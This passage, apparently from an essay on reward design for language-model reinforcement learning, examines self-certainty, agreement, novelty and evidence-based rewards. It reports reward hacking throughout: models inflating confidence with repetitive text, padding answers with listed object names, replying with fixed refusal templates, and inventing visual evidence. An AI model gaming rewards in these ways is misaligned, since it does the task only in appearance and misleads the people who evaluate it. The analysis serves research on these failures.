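| 0.997, 0.001, 0.001, 0.001 | 3.80 |

The reward has no upper limit, and its formula does not use the correct answer. Zhao and colleagues expected it to work because models tend to be less confident when a problem is hard or unfamiliar. A model might therefore become more confident by reasoning in more detail.

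Their method, Intuitor, replaces the checker's verdict in GRPO with self-certainty. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 7,500 maths problems and tested it on two sets of maths problems and two of programming problems. A second control rewarded *agreement*, giving an attempt 1 if its answer was the most common among the model's attempts at that problem.

| Training reward | MATH500 | GSM8K | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval-O |
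|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.4% | 67.3% | 9.3% | 23.6% |
| Correct answer | 63.6% | 82.6% | 8.5% | 34.1% |
| Agreement | 63.6% | 82.0% | 8.6% | 29.9% |
| Self-certainty | 61.2% | 79.2% | 15.3% | 41.6% |

Models rewarded for confidence did nearly as well at maths as models rewarded for correct answers, and better at programming, which was not part of either group's reward training. This is surprising because the confidence reward uses no information from outside the model.

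Two other studies from 2025 make this result less impressive. *No Free Lunch* found that internal feedback of this kind brings early gains followed by decline, and Intuitor's programming variant trained for only 50 steps, so it may have stopped before any decline. *Spurious Rewards*, by Shao and colleagues, found that models can improve even when the reward carries no information about which answers are right. An improvement under self-certainty therefore doesn't show that confidence was a good guide, because training may have brought out an ability the model already had. The smaller of Zhao and colleagues' two main models fits this explanation. Its GSM8K score rose from 0.2% before training, when much of its output was gibberish, to 71.1% after training on self-certainty, and it is very unlikely to have learned that much arithmetic from its own confidence.

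### Why confidence resembles satisfaction

A model can become more certain by reasoning well or just by writing text that is easy to predict. Suppose an answer has ten tokens, each with a self-certainty of 0.43. If the model adds 30 tokens repeating a phrase it has already used several times, each might have a self-certainty of 2.08, which would raise the average from 0.43 to 1.67. The model could also sharpen its probabilities everywhere without changing what it usually writes. Intuitor penalizes moving far from the original model, which limits both effects but doesn't remove the incentive.

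Rewarding a language model for reducing its uncertainty is like rewarding the corridor agent for reducing its hunger, since both rewards depend on lowering a quantity inside the agent. Metoyer's agents could set their needs to zero with a button. A language model can lower its uncertainty without one, because its reward is determined by the text and probabilities it outputs. This is a mild form of wireheading. It would be odd to call it the exercise of a capacity, since a model that is certain of a wrong answer gets as much reward as one that is certain of a right answer.

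Eating stops being rewarding once the hunger drive reaches zero, but self-certainty has no such stopping point because it can always rise. GRPO also compares attempts with each other, so the most confident of seven wrong answers gets a positive advantage however confident the model already is.

Suppose a model is rewarded for agreeing with the majority of its own attempts, and four of seven attempts answer 12, two give the correct answer, 15, and one answers 9. The four attempts that answer 12 get an advantage of 0.87 and the other three get −1.15, so training discourages the correct answer. Once all seven attempts agree, every advantage is 0 and the model stops learning from that problem, whether or not the shared answer is correct.

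### Paying for novelty

If all attempts at a hard question fail, outcome reward gives the model nothing to learn from. A bonus for novel reasoning could encourage it to try another approach. The exploration bonuses used in games can be adapted to text, but with some difficulty. Counting exact repeats is useless because they are rare, as in a large game world, so the designer has to decide which differences count as novel.

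Surprise is easy to measure because the model already assigns each token a probability. A reward of −ln *p* gives 0.69 for a token with a probability of 0.5 and 6.91 for one with a probability of 0.001. Rewarding surprise therefore has the opposite effect to rewarding self-certainty, and the model can earn the reward by choosing odd words. The noisy-television problem is also worse for a language model than for an agent in a grid world, because the model can generate its own noise, such as a string of random digits that no predictor can learn to anticipate.

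GRPO can give a tiny bonus as much effect as a correct answer. Suppose 16 attempts all fail and one of them gets a novelty bonus of 0.01. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, that attempt has an advantage of 3.87, the same as if it had been the only correct answer. The bonus has this effect too when all 16 attempts succeed. The bonus alone therefore determines the advantages on problems that are too hard or too easy for the model, but it matters little when some attempts succeed and others fail.

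These arguments come from the formulas and don't show how well a carefully designed bonus would work. More exploration is also risky when the checker has flaws, because it can help a model discover better hacks instead of better solutions (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*).

### Paying for evidence

In their own experiments, Yao and colleagues tested another reward for good practice. They trained models of four sizes to answer safe questions about images and refuse dangerous ones. The basic reward combined a score for the decision to answer or refuse with a score for using the same words as a reference answer. A second version also rewarded the model for basing its answer on what the image showed.

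To do this efficiently, they made a list of the things visible in each image. An answer earned 0.75 times the square root of the share of the list it mentioned. It lost 1.6 times the share of its content words that appeared in neither the list nor the reference answer.

An answer with ten content words, four of which are in neither place, gets a penalty of 0.64. If the answer mentions none of the 16 objects on a list and the model adds the names of ten of them, it gets a bonus of 0.59, and the penalty falls to 0.32 because the four stray words are now a smaller share of the answer. After a small length penalty, the reward is 0.81 higher, although the answer is no better. This increase is larger than the 0.5 reward for correctly deciding to answer a harmless question.

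A much larger model then judged whether each answer was a case of reward hacking.

| Model size (billions of parameters) | Hacking without evidence bonus | Hacking with evidence bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25.5% | 27.7% |
| 4 | 16.6% | 20.0% |
| 8 | 14.5% | 17.2% |
| 32 | 11.9% | 14.1% |

The bonus made hacking slightly more common at every model size. Each increase amounts to 7 to 11 answers out of 320, so the consistency across sizes is more convincing than any single row. On a larger test set that added questions whose risk was unclear, the bonus raised the smallest model's rate by more, from 30.6% to 36.7%.

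Yao and colleagues attribute the increase to models naming objects without using them as evidence. The formula makes this plausible, but the judge checked for generic answers, needless refusals and similar faults, and did not count ungrounded evidence separately. They do give an example of a trained model that answers a chart question correctly but invents the visual evidence.

When a large vision model, rather than a word list, checked the evidence, the bonus reduced hacking from 10.0% to 8.5%. Yao and colleagues conclude that the reliability of the check matters more than the amount of information in the reward. However, this test used questions about charts, so the task changed along with the check.

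A separate test gave a reward of 5 for one exact sentence of refusal, 1 for most other refusals and −1 for everything else. The judge classed between 45% and 68% of answers as hacking, depending on the model's size and the training method. In the worst runs, the models answered almost everything with a fixed template. Rewarding particular wording predictably produced that wording, and many easy-to-run checks for good practice also look for particular words.

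### Good practice or its appearance

Step scores come closest to Aristotle's idea that the value lies in the activity, because they assess the work as it happens, and a good step can earn its score even if the answer is wrong. But the scorer's only input is text, so it rewards any text it classifies as good reasoning, and it has given "Happy Birthday" the reward meant for careful mathematics.

*Thyme* (2025), which describes a model that reasons about images, tested two rewards of this kind. The first, a 72-billion-parameter model's score for the quality and logic of the whole reasoning process, reduced performance. The second was a plain exercise reward, given when the model being trained wrote code that ran successfully. With this reward, it wrote somewhat more code but did no better at the task. A narrower reward, for whether the end of the reasoning matched the final answer, worked better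 than either, and such a match is easier to check than the quality of reasoning.

Useful habits can also appear without being rewarded directly. DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero model on outcome rewards and counted ten words that suggest reflection, such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify". These words became five to seven times as frequent during training. Longer answers alone would raise the count, and a model can write "wait" without reconsidering anything. Still, checking its work helps a model get the right answer, so outcome reward reinforces checking. It does so only as long as checking improves results, and it does not encourage reasoning that people can follow.

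DeepSeek's models tended to mix languages in their reasoning, so DeepSeek added a separate reward for keeping to one language. In a test on a smaller model, the mixing grew worse without this reward and stayed under control with it. With the reward, the model did about as well at maths and slightly worse at programming. DeepSeek accepted the loss because it wanted readable reasoning for its own sake. In this case, a program could measure readability directly.
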